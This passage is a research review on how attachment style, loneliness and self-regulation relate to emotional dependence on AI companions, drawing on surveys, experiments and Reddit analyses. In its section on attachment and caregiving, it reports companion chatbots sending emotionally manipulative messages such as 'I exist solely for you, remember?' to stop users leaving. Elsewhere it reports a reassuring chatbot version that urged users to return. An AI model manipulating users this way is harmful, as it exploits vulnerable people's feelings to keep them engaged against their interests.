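*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities of companion users. Its dependence score combines problematic use with emotional dependence. The score includes failing to cut down, feeling anxious without the companion and needing it for emotional stability.

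Liu and colleagues proposed that people who see their companion as human-like find it more satisfying, and that people who find it satisfying depend on it more. By satisfying, they mean that the conversations meet the psychological needs to feel connected, capable and free to be oneself. They found both links in their data. They mainly wanted to know whether loneliness strengthens the second link, but they also ran an exploratory check with attachment anxiety in place of loneliness.

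They found an interaction between satisfaction and attachment anxiety of 0.084 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.144). All scores are in standard deviations, so the link between satisfaction and dependence gets 0.084 steeper with each standard deviation of attachment anxiety. One standard deviation more satisfaction goes with about 0.22 standard deviations more dependence at low attachment anxiety, about 0.31 at average anxiety and about 0.39 at high anxiety.

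The first link, from seeing the companion as human-like to finding it satisfying, has a coefficient of 0.569. Multiplying the two links gives the indirect association for a person whose attachment anxiety is A standard deviations from the average:

indirect association = 0.569 × (0.308 + 0.084A)

Liu and colleagues report values of 0.128 at low attachment anxiety (A = −1), 0.175 at average anxiety and 0.223 at high anxiety (A = 1).

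Among users with high attachment anxiety, those who see their companion as one standard deviation more human-like should score 0.223 standard deviations higher on dependence, counting only the effect that runs through satisfaction. Among users with low attachment anxiety, the expected difference is 0.128, about a tenth of a standard deviation smaller. The interaction with loneliness, which was nearly the same size (0.086), explained less than 1% of the variation in dependence scores.

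According to the formula, the indirect association would reach zero at 3.7 standard deviations below average attachment anxiety, and almost nobody scores that low. As in Heng and Zhang's survey, the trait changes the size of an association but not its direction.

Even this small interaction may not be reliable. The interaction with loneliness was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues included only users of the five companion products named in the survey. They don't report the same check for attachment anxiety, which overlapped considerably with loneliness. The dependence questionnaire also shares content with the one on seeing the companion as human-like, since the first includes feeling understood by the companion and the second includes the companion's ability to understand subtle meanings.

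Attachment anxiety on its own was only weakly correlated with dependence in this sample (about 0.2, after allowing for measurement error), whereas Heng and Zhang found a correlation of 0.475 with problematic use. The two research teams recruited different kinds of users and asked different questions, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

A more basic reason neither survey could have found a crossover is that someone who has never used a chatbot can't be dependent on one, so using one can only raise dependence or leave it at zero. Attachment anxiety can make this harm larger or smaller, but can't turn it into a benefit. Finding a crossover requires measuring an outcome that chatbot use can improve or worsen, such as loneliness or well-being.

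Users who are attached to AI may also be doing well in other respects. Across five studies with 1,259 participants, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026, *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*) found that people who were more attached to AI tended to be lonelier and more anxiously attached, but attachment to AI was also associated with positive well-being. Some anxious users may have replaced another habit with AI use, since earlier studies cited by Heng and Zhang link attachment anxiety to problematic smartphone use and gaming.

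### Easier than people, but no more comforting

In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. They found no significant relationship between attachment anxiety and how often people used chatbots or how much emotional support they felt they got from them. If many anxious people had evenings like Ines's, we might expect both to be higher among them.

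Attachment anxiety was associated with finding chatbots easier to deal with than people, for example because it is easier to be open with them. The correlation was only 0.15, so attachment anxiety accounted for about 2% of the variation. In the younger group, each additional point of attachment anxiety (on a five-point scale) was associated with 0.33 points more ease (on a seven-point scale). The estimate for the older group was 0.21 points, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

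These results fit the start of Ines's evening better than the rest of it. An anxious person may find it easier to tell a chatbot about a fear of rejection, yet get no more comfort from the reply than anyone else would. Greenwood and Shang suggest that an easy conversation may not be as emotionally rewarding as it is appealing. Ease might also explain part of what Wang and colleagues found, because their measure of emotional engagement includes whether users find it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people.

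Greenwood and Shang's findings don't rule out a link with dependence, though. Their question about frequency covered every kind of use, so a person who asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets all day counts as a frequent user. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect either casual enjoyment or a central role in managing emotions. Greenwood and Shang's survey also gave general assistants as its examples of chatbots, whereas Liu and colleagues recruited from companion communities, where people who get comfort from chatbots are probably more common.

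### Companions as targets for attachment and care

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions provoke unusually strong attachment. A pet is available and doesn't judge, but it can't say anything sympathetic. A friend can, but friends are sometimes busy and sometimes disapprove. A companion is always available, avoids judgement and seems to understand and validate what the user feels. ("Hyper" here refers to the strength of the response and not to hyperactivation, which is a strategy of anxious people.)

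This comparison is a theoretical argument, and De Freitas describes its categories as ideal types. It also concerns users in general. If everyone becomes strongly attached to companions, average dependence could be high without attachment anxiety making much difference.

De Freitas also argues that companions can make users want to look after them. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages kept people engaged longer. A user who leaves anyway loses a source of comfort and abandons a companion that seems to need them.

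Anxious users might respond especially strongly to such messages. Ines might find it reassuring when her companion begs her to stay, since someone who begs probably isn't about to leave her. But De Freitas doesn't single out anxious people here. He names adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets as possibly more vulnerable.

He does apply the idea of hyperactivation to companions that turn out to be unreliable. If an update changes a companion's personality, or if the companion responds badly in a crisis, its support may seem inconsistent, and inconsistent support makes people anxious about their attachments to each other. The prediction that a companion's constant availability will calm anxious users therefore depends on the product staying much the same.

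De Freitas makes two testable predictions. The first is that pleading messages will work better on users if an experimenter first strengthens their attachment to the companion. The second is that feeling responsible for the companion will help explain why some users spend time with a chatbot instead of with people, even after researchers account for those users' search for comfort. Measuring attachment anxiety before testing the first prediction would show whether anxious users find it harder to leave.

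### Which came first

The surveys by Heng and Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and Greenwood and Shang are cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time. So is a survey of 277 companion users by Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), which relates attachment style to intimacy with companions. Such data can't show whether anxiety or dependence came first. Attachment anxiety may make people dependent on chatbots, but people who rely on a chatbot may also get less practice with human disagreements and become more afraid of rejection. Or a recent breakup may have left someone both afraid of abandonment and in need of company at night.

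Finding a plausible mediator doesn't establish the causal order. Heng and Zhang report correlations of 0.502 between attachment anxiety and emotional attachment, 0.799 between emotional attachment and problematic use, and 0.475 between attachment anxiety and problematic use. Considering only these three variables, if anxiety leads to emotional attachment to the chatbot, which then leads to problematic use, emotional attachment accounts for 79% of the association between anxiety and problematic use. If anxiety instead leads to problematic use, and emotional attachment grows out of the hours spent with the chatbot, problematic use accounts for 69% of the association between anxiety and emotional attachment. Both analyses look like successful mediation, so the correlations aren't enough to determine which is right.

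*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 publications on engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it. Only 22 provided direct evidence on the correlates or consequences of such use, and none of those supported a firm causal conclusion.

A better study would measure attachment anxiety before people first download a companion, then measure anxiety, dependence and well-being every few months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a similar 12-month study of loneliness among adults in four English-speaking countries. It suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that this may make them lonelier over time. If attachment anxiety and dependence influence each other in the same way, repeated surveys could separate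 the two effects, which a single survey would record only in combination. Researchers would still have to ask about events such as breakups, which can change both anxiety and dependence.

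## Avoidant and secure users, and whether a chatbot is an attachment figure

An AI companion may appeal to people with high attachment avoidance, even though they dislike closeness and rarely ask for comfort. Much of their dislike of closeness comes from other people's needs and expectations, and a companion makes few such demands.

### Deactivation

When anxious people feel threatened, they try harder to get close to someone. Avoidant people have usually learned to expect no help when they ask for it, so they suppress the need. Psychologists call this deactivation. It includes playing down the threat, keeping worries private and insisting on coping alone. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) links it to telling other people less and expecting less response from them.

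Suppose Marek is avoidant and his father goes into hospital. When his wife asks how he is feeling, he says he's fine and goes out to clear the gutters. This spares him a conversation he expects to go badly, but he never finds out whether it would have gone well, so he will probably do the same next time.

Deactivation seems to hide the need for comfort rather than remove it. In a 2004 experiment, Mikulincer, Dolev and Shaver asked people to suppress thoughts of a painful breakup. Avoidant people did this well, but the thoughts came back when they also had to remember a long number. So Marek may still want comfort, even if he would deny it.

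### Two predictions from research on religion

Marek might treat a companion the way he treats people. He would ask it about visiting hours and a drug's side effects, and close the app when it asked how he was coping. Or he might tell it at one in the morning that he is frightened, because it won't cry, need looking after or bring the subject up the next morning.

Psychologists of religion have considered the same two possibilities. Many believers turn to God for comfort, and the psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick asked how their attachment to other people affects this. The correspondence hypothesis is that people relate to God much as they relate to other people, so someone who finds people distant will also find God distant. The compensation hypothesis is that people who lack secure relationships with others turn to God as a substitute.

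Both hypotheses have some support. In 1990, Kirkpatrick and Shaver reported that people who remembered their mothers as cold and rejecting were more likely to have had a sudden religious conversion, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. The psychologist Pehr Granqvist later argued that secure people tend to adopt their parents' faith, while insecure people's faith depends more on their need to manage distress and changes more abruptly.

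Kirkpatrick's version of the compensation hypothesis predicts only who will form a bond, whereas the version in the chatbot debate predicts who will benefit. If Marek confided in a companion every night for a year, he would fit Kirkpatrick's version even if he ended the year no better off.

Research on older technology is also mixed. Ciriello and colleagues cite a study in which avoidant people sent fewer text messages but relied more on email, where nobody expects an immediate reply. But *Relationship between attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance*, a study of digital addictions among students, cites a review of 32 studies in which both anxious and avoidant attachment predicted social media addiction. One explanation is that insecurely attached people go online to make up for affection they lack.

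### Loneliness and intimacy among 277 companion users

To see how attachment style affects closeness to a companion, Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 active users, most of them from online communities for Replika. More than half talked to their companion several times a day. Participants rated their loneliness, their attachment to romantic partners and their intimacy with the companion on scales from 1 to 7. The intimacy questions included whether they could share their deepest thoughts with the companion and whether they felt it accepted them.

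Across the whole sample, lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy (a standardised coefficient of 0.134). Older users also reported more, and age was a stronger predictor (0.270). The researchers estimated the link between loneliness and intimacy separately for four attachment styles. The table shows how much intimacy changed with each additional point of loneliness. The group sizes are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

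| Style | Anxiety | Avoidance | Users | Change in intimacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | low | low | 153 | −0.174 | −0.365 to 0.015 |
| Avoidant | low | high | 28 | +0.374 | 0.058 to 0.689 |
| Anxious | high | low | 50 | +0.097 | −0.071 to 0.265 |
| Ambivalent | high | high | 46 | +0.262 | 0.055 to 0.468 |

Lonelier avoidant and ambivalent users felt closer to their companions than less lonely users with the same style. Lonelier secure users felt less close, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no link between loneliness and closeness in this group. The result for anxious users is also compatible with no link. The evidence for a difference between secure and avoidant users is stronger (p = 0.004), although it depends on only 28 avoidant people. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the difference between avoidant and anxious users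 could be due to chance.

Ciriello and colleagues think avoidant users open up to an AI companion because it feels controllable and safe. They think secure users treat it as an extra tool and turn to people when they are lonely.

### What the four categories leave out

Ciriello and colleagues assigned these styles using a 12-item questionnaire related to the ECR-R, which produces the same two scores, for anxiety and avoidance. They divided each scale into low and high, and each combination defines a style. They use "ambivalent" for people who score high on both scales, though other researchers have used the word for people who are mainly anxious.

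Fraley advises against this kind of sorting. With the original scores, the researchers could have used all 277 people to estimate the role of avoidance, instead of comparing a group of 28 with the others. The categories still allow a cruder comparison. Among users with low anxiety, the slope is 0.548 higher when avoidance is high (0.374 versus −0.174). Among users with high anxiety, it is only 0.165 higher. Avoidance may therefore matter less in people who are also anxious, but the groups are too small to be sure.

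Who counts as secure also depends on where researchers cut the scales. Ciriello and colleagues describe a median split, which should put about half the sample on each side, yet only 35% of their users counted as high in anxiety and 27% as high in avoidance. They classed 55% as secure, compared with 27% in Wang and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users, which used median splits on a similar questionnaire. Some of this gap may be real, but a median split makes a large secure majority almost impossible.

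### Does the survey favour compensation?

The results for avoidant users look like compensation in Kirkpatrick's sense, but they concern how intimacy changes with loneliness, not how high it is. Suppose a secure user and an avoidant user both score 2 for loneliness and report intimacy of 5.5 and 3.0 (invented numbers). Using the slopes from the table, if their loneliness scores were 6, the secure user would report intimacy of about 4.8 and the avoidant user about 4.5. The avoidant user would be less close to the companion at both levels of loneliness, as correspondence predicts, but would still feel closer to it when lonelier. Ciriello and colleagues do not report the average intimacy for each style, so both hypotheses could be partly right.

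A survey of companion users would also miss avoidant people who stay away from chatbots. Only 10% of this sample counted as avoidant, compared with 23 to 25% in the population studies that Ciriello and colleagues cite. The gap could be due to differences in measurement or to avoidant people's lack of interest in companions. The 28 avoidant users in the sample may not be typical of avoidant people.

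Ciriello and colleagues treat loneliness as the cause of intimacy with a companion, but acknowledge that the influence could run the other way. Perhaps intimacy relieves loneliness in secure users, who become more confident with their friends, and deepens it in avoidant users, who see even less of people. That would be a crossover interaction, and it would produce the same slopes. If loneliness came first, we could learn from the survey who gets close to a companion, but not who is better off for it.

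### Avoidant users of ChatGPT

General assistants attract people who aren't looking for a relationship, so studies of them avoid some of the selection problem. Wang and colleagues surveyed 168 young adults who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks, and 105 of them supplied usable chat histories.

Users with higher avoidance trusted ChatGPT less (a standardised coefficient of −0.15) and were less likely to feel that it made them more capable (−0.17). The trust question was only about whether ChatGPT provides accurate information, so it doesn't show whether avoidant users would trust it with a secret. Emotional engagement is a closer measure of that, and it was unrelated to avoidance (0.01), as was the number of messages people sent.

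A result of zero fits neither prediction well. It could mean that avoidance doesn't affect whether people confide in ChatGPT, or that some avoidant users confide more than average and others less. Loneliness might separate the two groups, as the companion survey suggests, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their analysis.

They also read 100 messages from ten highly avoidant users and 100 from ten highly anxious ones. Of the avoidant users' messages, 77 asked for technical or homework help and 7 were self-expression, compared with 59 and 13 of the anxious users' messages. The examples of self-expression from avoidant users revealed little about them. One asked what they would look like as a cartoon character. The comparison had no secure group, so it isn't clear whether the avoidant users were unusually reserved or the anxious ones unusually open.

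Lin and Hou interviewed seven students, all in romantic relationships. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture. Students of every style found ChatGPT a safe place to express feelings. For the avoidant students, part of the appeal was that they tended to feel like a burden to their partners. One said there was no need to worry about hurting an AI's feelings, and another described ChatGPT as a possible crutch, "so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being".

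This last student seems to fit both predictions. The student opens up to the chatbot, as compensation would suggest, but does so to keep a partner at a distance, which is deactivation. So an avoidant person who confides in a chatbot has not necessarily become less avoidant.

Confiding in a chatbot could still help users confide in people. Some of the students used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts before talking to someone, and Lin and Hou suggest that it could be a low-stakes place to practise expressing emotion. If Marek first describes his fear about his father to a chatbot, he may find it easier to tell his wife. The study interviewed only a few students, once each, so it can't show how often this happens.

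### What counts as an attachment figure

Kirkpatrick's hypotheses assume that God can serve as an attachment figure, and applying them to chatbots invites the same question. Attachment, in Bowlby's sense, is more than liking someone or seeing them often. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, lists four classical criteria:

- **Seeking closeness:** the person wants to stay near the attachment figure.
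- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed.
- **Secure base:** the figure's support gives the person the confidence to explore.
- **Distress at separation:** the person is upset when the figure is gone.

It is hard to judge whether a user seeks physical closeness to a chatbot. A toddler who crosses a room to reach their mother shows a preference for her, but most people carry a phone anyway, so having a companion app with them doesn't necessarily show a preference for it.

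Companions are well suited to being a safe haven because they are available whenever someone is upset, but it is harder for them to be a secure base. Leila used her companion as something like a secure base when she practised a difficult talk with it and then called her sister. Jonas got comfort from his companion but did less with other people afterwards. Wang and colleagues leave open whether anxious users treat chatbots as a secure base, and researchers can't find out by asking only whether users feel comforted.

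Distress at separation doesn't by itself show that a chatbot is an attachment figure, because people can be upset at losing many things. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which users felt incomplete without access to AI. Some researchers took this as a sign of an emotional bond, but a programmer who relies on an assistant for work might feel much the same during an outage.

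One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the user would accept a replacement. The programmer would probably be happy with an equally good assistant, while someone attached to a particular companion might not be. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes testing whether difficulty adapting to the loss of one AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established disorder.

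### Measuring attachment to AI

Researchers have defined attachment to AI differently. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines it as a one-way, non-reciprocal bond, whereas *What is Digital Attachment?* includes reciprocal responsiveness among its defining features. Kasturiratna and Hartanto linked attachment to AI with loneliness using a 15-item scale that covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. The classical criteria for attachment don't include replacing people or moral concern, so a high score on this scale doesn't establish attachment in Bowlby's sense.

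Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) describes a questionnaire that Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio built to measure anxiety and avoidance towards AI itself. Someone with high anxiety towards AI wants reassurance from it and worries about getting an inadequate response, while someone with high avoidance prefers to keep an emotional distance from it.

This scale could test Kirkpatrick's hypotheses more directly than a survey of intimacy. The correspondence hypothesis predicts that people who are avoidant with partners will also be avoidant with AI, whereas the compensation hypothesis predicts that at least some of them will be much less avoidant with AI than with people. But the scale can't establish that AI is an attachment figure, because a person who regards ChatGPT as a search engine will also prefer emotional distance, without suppressing any need for closeness.

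### The evidence for attachment and addiction

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared research with the strict definitions in a 2026 review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan reports that they examined 12 studies, two of them preprints, of robots, scripted chatbots and newer AI systems. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these technologies, but that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

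One of the 12 studies was a survey of students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This support might mean that Replika was a safe haven for them, but it doesn't show that they explored more confidently because of it or would be distressed to lose it.

Evidence that someone is attached to a chatbot does not by itself show that they are addicted to it. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance or to improve a mood is not in itself a disorder. Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, neglecting other parts of life for it or continuing despite real harm. Researchers don't always separate attachment from addiction. One paper covered in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that is hard to give up. Under this definition, evidence of a strong bond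 can be mistaken for evidence of addiction.

Research on attachment between people and robots is similarly loose. Dolan reports that Mitchell and Jeon's review, *Exploring Emotional Connections*, argued that this work rarely rests on established attachment theories.

Impram and colleagues conclude only that evidence is missing, which leaves open whether some users are truly attached. Studies that didn't examine separation can't show that users would cope well with it. The review was also not exhaustive, and the team had to go back and verify each study because the records of the original search had not survived. It covered work from 2010 to 2025, and findings about a care robot or a scripted chatbot may not apply to a companion that remembers earlier conversations.

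### Why attachment style could matter anyway

Attachment style can predict how people use a chatbot even if they aren't attached to it. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, attachment anxiety and avoidance also predict trust in institutions, help-seeking at work and the strength of bonds with television characters. Employees may avoid asking colleagues for help because they expect little from others, even if they aren't attached to those colleagues, and they could bring the same expectation to ChatGPT.

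Attachment style also affects what a person's other relationships lack. Someone who can't ask a partner for comfort has more reason to look for it elsewhere, such as in a chatbot, a game or alcohol. The links between attachment style and chatbot use are therefore weak evidence that a user's bond with a chatbot is an attachment.

The nature of the bond matters more for predicting long-term effects. If a companion can become an attachment figure, years of reliable replies might change what an avoidant person expects of others, but there is less reason to expect this if it is only a convenient way to express feelings. Either way, Marek's marriage could be affected, because once he has told the companion about his father, he may feel less need to tell his wife and keep telling her he's fine.

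## Self-regulation: managing moods and limiting use

Attachment style may help explain whom people turn to for comfort, but whether they can stop once they have had enough depends on self-regulation, which includes both self-control and the ability to calm oneself. A person could find an AI companion hard to give up because they lack the self-control to put the phone down or because they can't calm down without it.

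### Habit and relief

Suppose Jonas starts opening his companion in bed because he is bored. After a few weeks he opens it without deciding to. He means to close it at midnight because he has work at eight, but at one he is still typing. This can happen even if he isn't unhappy. Weak self-control lets the habit form, because he rarely stops himself early on, and it later makes it harder to keep to a limit. Many pastimes can become habits in this way, and in one trial that De Freitas describes, word games were more habit-forming than a companion.

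Ines, by contrast, has plenty of self-control in most of her life and gets up at six to run. But she has few ways of calming down when she is upset, so she keeps going back to the companion for quick relief.

If a time limit locked the app at midnight, Jonas would probably go to sleep, but Ines would still be upset and would have one fewer way of dealing with it.

Seeking relief from a companion can also become a habit. After months of opening the app when she is upset, Ines may start opening it on calm evenings too. One user surveyed for *The Rise of AI Companions* reported spending hours talking to chatbots and called them an unhealthy way of coping with loneliness that offered "immediate gratification". Another user felt an urge to chat when low, but then remembered that the bot was fictitious and felt lonelier.

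### Explanations from research on internet use

Long before people had AI companions, researchers debated the roles of habit and relief while trying to explain why some people couldn't stop using the internet. In 2003, the communication researcher Robert LaRose and his colleagues proposed that so-called internet addiction was deficient self-regulation, a state in which conscious self-control is weakened. They built on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people control their behaviour by observing it, comparing it with a standard and reacting to the result, for example with pride or guilt.

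Each of these steps can fail. Jonas may not notice how long he has been typing, may not know how much is too much, or may know he has passed that point but not mind enough to stop. Once opening the app is automatic, he also observes himself less, which makes the habit harder to break. LaRose's group also found that depression, and media habits people had formed to relieve it, were associated with weaker self-regulation.

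Scott Caplan, another communication researcher, proposed a model of problematic internet use in 2010 in which going online for relief can lead to loss of control. In his model, some people prefer to socialise online because it feels safer than meeting face to face. This preference makes them more likely to use the internet to manage their moods. Both the preference and the mood management make deficient self-regulation more likely, which Caplan defines as using the internet compulsively and being preoccupied with it when offline. Deficient self-regulation then leads to trouble at work or with other people.

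Daniel Kardefelt-Winther's theory of compensatory internet use, from 2014, starts with the person's circumstances. People go online to escape a problem or to get something their lives don't provide, and this can be an understandable response even if it causes new problems. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, which applies the theory to chatbots, contrasts it with research that treats heavy internet use as compulsive and pathological. (Unlike the compensation hypothesis, the theory is about why people use a chatbot, not who benefits.)

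These explanations differ on what would happen if the user's life improved. Suppose Jonas's two old friends start ringing him every Sunday. If he was using the companion to make up for their silence, as Kardefelt-Winther's theory suggests, he should use it less. If he was using it out of habit, as LaRose's suggests, he may carry on, because the habit no longer depends on the reason he started. Caplan's model suggests that his use would depend largely on whether he has come to prefer the companion to his friends.

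The one-off surveys Yan reviewed can't settle this, although they link chatbot use to loneliness, depression and low self-esteem, which fits the compensatory account. A better test would follow users through a life change, such as a new job or a move to a new city.

### Learning or outsourcing

Under the compensation hypothesis, people who are bad at managing their feelings could also be the ones who gain most from a chatbot. When Ines says she feels awful, it could help her name the feeling (labelling) by asking whether she is angry, hurt or ashamed. It could then help her find a less upsetting interpretation of Tom's silence (reappraisal) by asking what else might explain it. Someone who already does these things would learn little from the chatbot, but Ines might learn a lot.

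*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) discusses how a chatbot might serve as an outside support for managing emotions, or might get in the way of a person's own efforts. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common.

Ines feels better while using the chatbot whether she is learning to manage her moods or outsourcing that work, so the difference should appear when she has to manage without it. If she has learned something, she should cope better alone with a new upset than she did before she had the chatbot, and she should need it less over the months. If she has outsourced the work, she will feel better only when the chatbot is there, and she may get worse at coping alone through lack of practice.

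*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Chun Wang, 2026) tested how people cope without the chatbot, but only a few minutes after they had used it. In the experiment, 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, recalled a recent upsetting event and discussed it, in three turns each, with one of two randomly assigned versions of a companion. The coaching version labelled the feeling, invited another interpretation and helped the user choose something to do. The reassuring version soothed the user, stressed that it would always be available and encouraged them to come back for comfort. Participants rated the two versions as equally warm and helpful.

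After a three-minute break, participants read about a new setback and, without using AI, wrote down how they would deal with it. The table shows their average scores. The written strategies were scored from 0 to 12, and all other scales run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Coaching | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in negative feelings during the chat | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| Fall in negative feelings during the task without AI | 0.99 | 0.71 |
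| Quality of the written strategy | 7.92 | 7.56 |
| Feeling that they would need the AI for similar relief | 3.31 | 4.32 |
| Intention to rely on the AI | 3.05 | 3.68 |

Both versions relieved distress about equally, so how much better a user feels after a chat is a poor guide to what they have learned. The difference in scores for the written strategies was small, but it is more convincing than the self-reports because the raters didn't know which version people had used.

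The larger differences, in needing and relying on the AI, are harder to interpret. The reassuring version had told people to come back, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just read. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so coaching may have taught people something, or reassurance may have left them less able to cope than they would have been with no chatbot. Wang avoids calling the result emotional dependence, which a single short conversation can't establish.

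The experiment also didn't measure how well people managed their emotions beforehand, so it can't show whether those who managed them poorly gained most. A direct test would add that measure, a group without a chatbot and a follow-up several weeks later. People who manage their emotions poorly might gain most from the coaching version and lose most from the reassuring one. If so, whether a companion helps them would depend on whether it coaches or reassures.

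Researchers also need suitable questionnaires for such a test. *Development and validation of the AI-assisted psychoemotional regulation scale (ERP-IA-6)* points out that established questionnaires ask about general strategies for managing emotions, not about AI's role in them. Someone who reports often looking at problems in a new light may do so only when a chatbot suggests it. The paper also describes the evidence that AI improves emotion regulation as preliminary.

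### The missing test

A limited search found no study that measured self-control or emotion regulation before people started using a companion and then tested whether the effect on their well-being or a similar outcome depended on it. Such a study may exist, but until one is found, the claim that companions help people who regulate themselves well and harm those who don't is still a hypothesis.

The closest evidence is indirect. Some of it is about who develops problematic use rather than who ends up better or worse off, and some is about schoolwork or the internet in general.

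### Motives and impulsivity over a year

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 149 American adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. At its end, they rated four motives for using AI: escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. A year later, 114 of them answered questions about problematic use.

Before the experiment, participants also completed a measure of impulsivity, which is close to the opposite of self-control. Its correlation with problematic use over a year later was only 0.06. But with 114 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.24 by a rough calculation, so there could still be a modest link. The people who dropped out were also more impulsive than those who stayed, by about half a standard deviation. If impulsive people find it hardest to stop using chatbots, the study may have lost some of the people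 most relevant to this question. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

Motives were better predictors. A year later, people whose overall motivation had been one standard deviation higher scored about 0.37 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale of problematic use. All four motives predicted it, and the study could not reliably distinguish between them. Under the compensatory account, escape and company should matter more than getting things done, but a sample this small could easily miss such a difference.

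Suh and colleagues then asked whether motives led to problematic use through how often people used AI or what they used it for. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 52% of the link between the escape motive and problematic use, and 77% of the link between the company motive and problematic use. Frequency of use accounted for 17% and 22%, respectively. This seems to support the relief route, in which people get into trouble because they rely on AI to feel better.

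But part of this result may come from the questionnaires. The researchers' adapted scale of problematic use includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher almost by definition. The researchers also removed the scale's question about trying and failing to cut down, one of the clearest signs of lost control, because it overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. And because they didn't measure problematic use at the start, some people may have had the problem before they rated their motives.

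### Emotion regulation and internet addiction

A study of internet use from before AI companions became popular comes closer to separating habit from relief. *Relationship between Difficulty in Emotion Regulation and Internet Addiction in College Students* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 500 students in Taiwan, and 324 of them again a year later, using the Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale. One of the scale's six parts measures trouble controlling impulses when upset, and another measures having few strategies for feeling better, which is Ines's problem.

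At the start, 268 of the 324 students were not addicted to the internet by the study's cut-off, and 20 of these were addicted a year later. These 20 had begun with more trouble controlling their impulses (an average of 13.4 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 10.8 among those who stayed unaddicted). No other part of the questionnaire predicted new addiction. This tentatively favours weak control, rather than a lack of strategies, as the explanation. With only 20 new cases, the study could easily have missed other links, and the impulse questions concern control when upset, so they don't fully separate habit from mood.

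The link with impulse control was statistically significant among men but not among women. This is weak evidence that the link differs between the sexes, because only nine men and eleven women became addicted, and Tsai and colleagues did not test for a difference.

Of the 56 students who were addicted at the start, 26 no longer were a year later, and none of the six parts predicted which students recovered. The traits that make a habit likely to form may not determine whether it lasts.

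The study also tested whether internet addiction makes people worse at managing emotions, as the outsourcing worry would suggest, and found no sign that it does. Students who were addicted at the start had more difficulty managing their emotions than the others, but their difficulties did not grow more than the others' over the year. The researchers didn't ask what students did online, though, and gaming may affect emotion regulation differently from being comforted.

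### Self-control among students who use ChatGPT

For *Harnessing Self-Control and AI*, Besalti (2025) surveyed 449 university students in Turkey about their self-control, their academic well-being and how much they used ChatGPT for tasks such as course assignments. Students who used ChatGPT more had slightly less self-control (a standardised coefficient of −0.13), and students with more self-control had higher academic well-being (0.21). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a tiny indirect association, about −0.03, between ChatGPT use and academic well-being through self-control.

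Besalti models self-control as a mediator, where ChatGPT use weakens self-control and weaker self-control lowers well-being. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* also finds a negative link between self-control and AI dependence, but it models the effect in the other direction, with more self-control making students less dependent. Neither study tests whether AI use affects students with strong and weak self-control differently. Besalti could have tested this by adding an interaction between ChatGPT use and self-control to the model of well-being.

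These students mostly weren't looking for company, but some students with weak self-control may be. Besalti describes research by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which university students with less self-control used AI tools more often for social interaction and academic tasks, and less often to settle everyday doubts.

### Users who try to stop

Forum posts give a better sense than questionnaires of what losing control is like. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Self-regulation difficulties were the largest group of themes, with 457 of the 1,185 posts in the paper's breakdown. Of these, 153 were about relapse, recovery and support from others.

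One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Another had deleted social media and AI apps and was trying to rebuild a routine with exercise and time with other people. Relapses are especially informative because, unlike heavy use alone, they show people failing to keep a limit they set themselves.

The proportion doesn't show how common the problem is, because one of the forums is for people who have it, and people who stopped easily have little reason to post there. Zhu and colleagues also use "self-regulation difficulties" broadly, to include harmful chatbot replies and embarrassment at having submitted AI-generated work that contained errors, neither of which has to involve a failure to stop.

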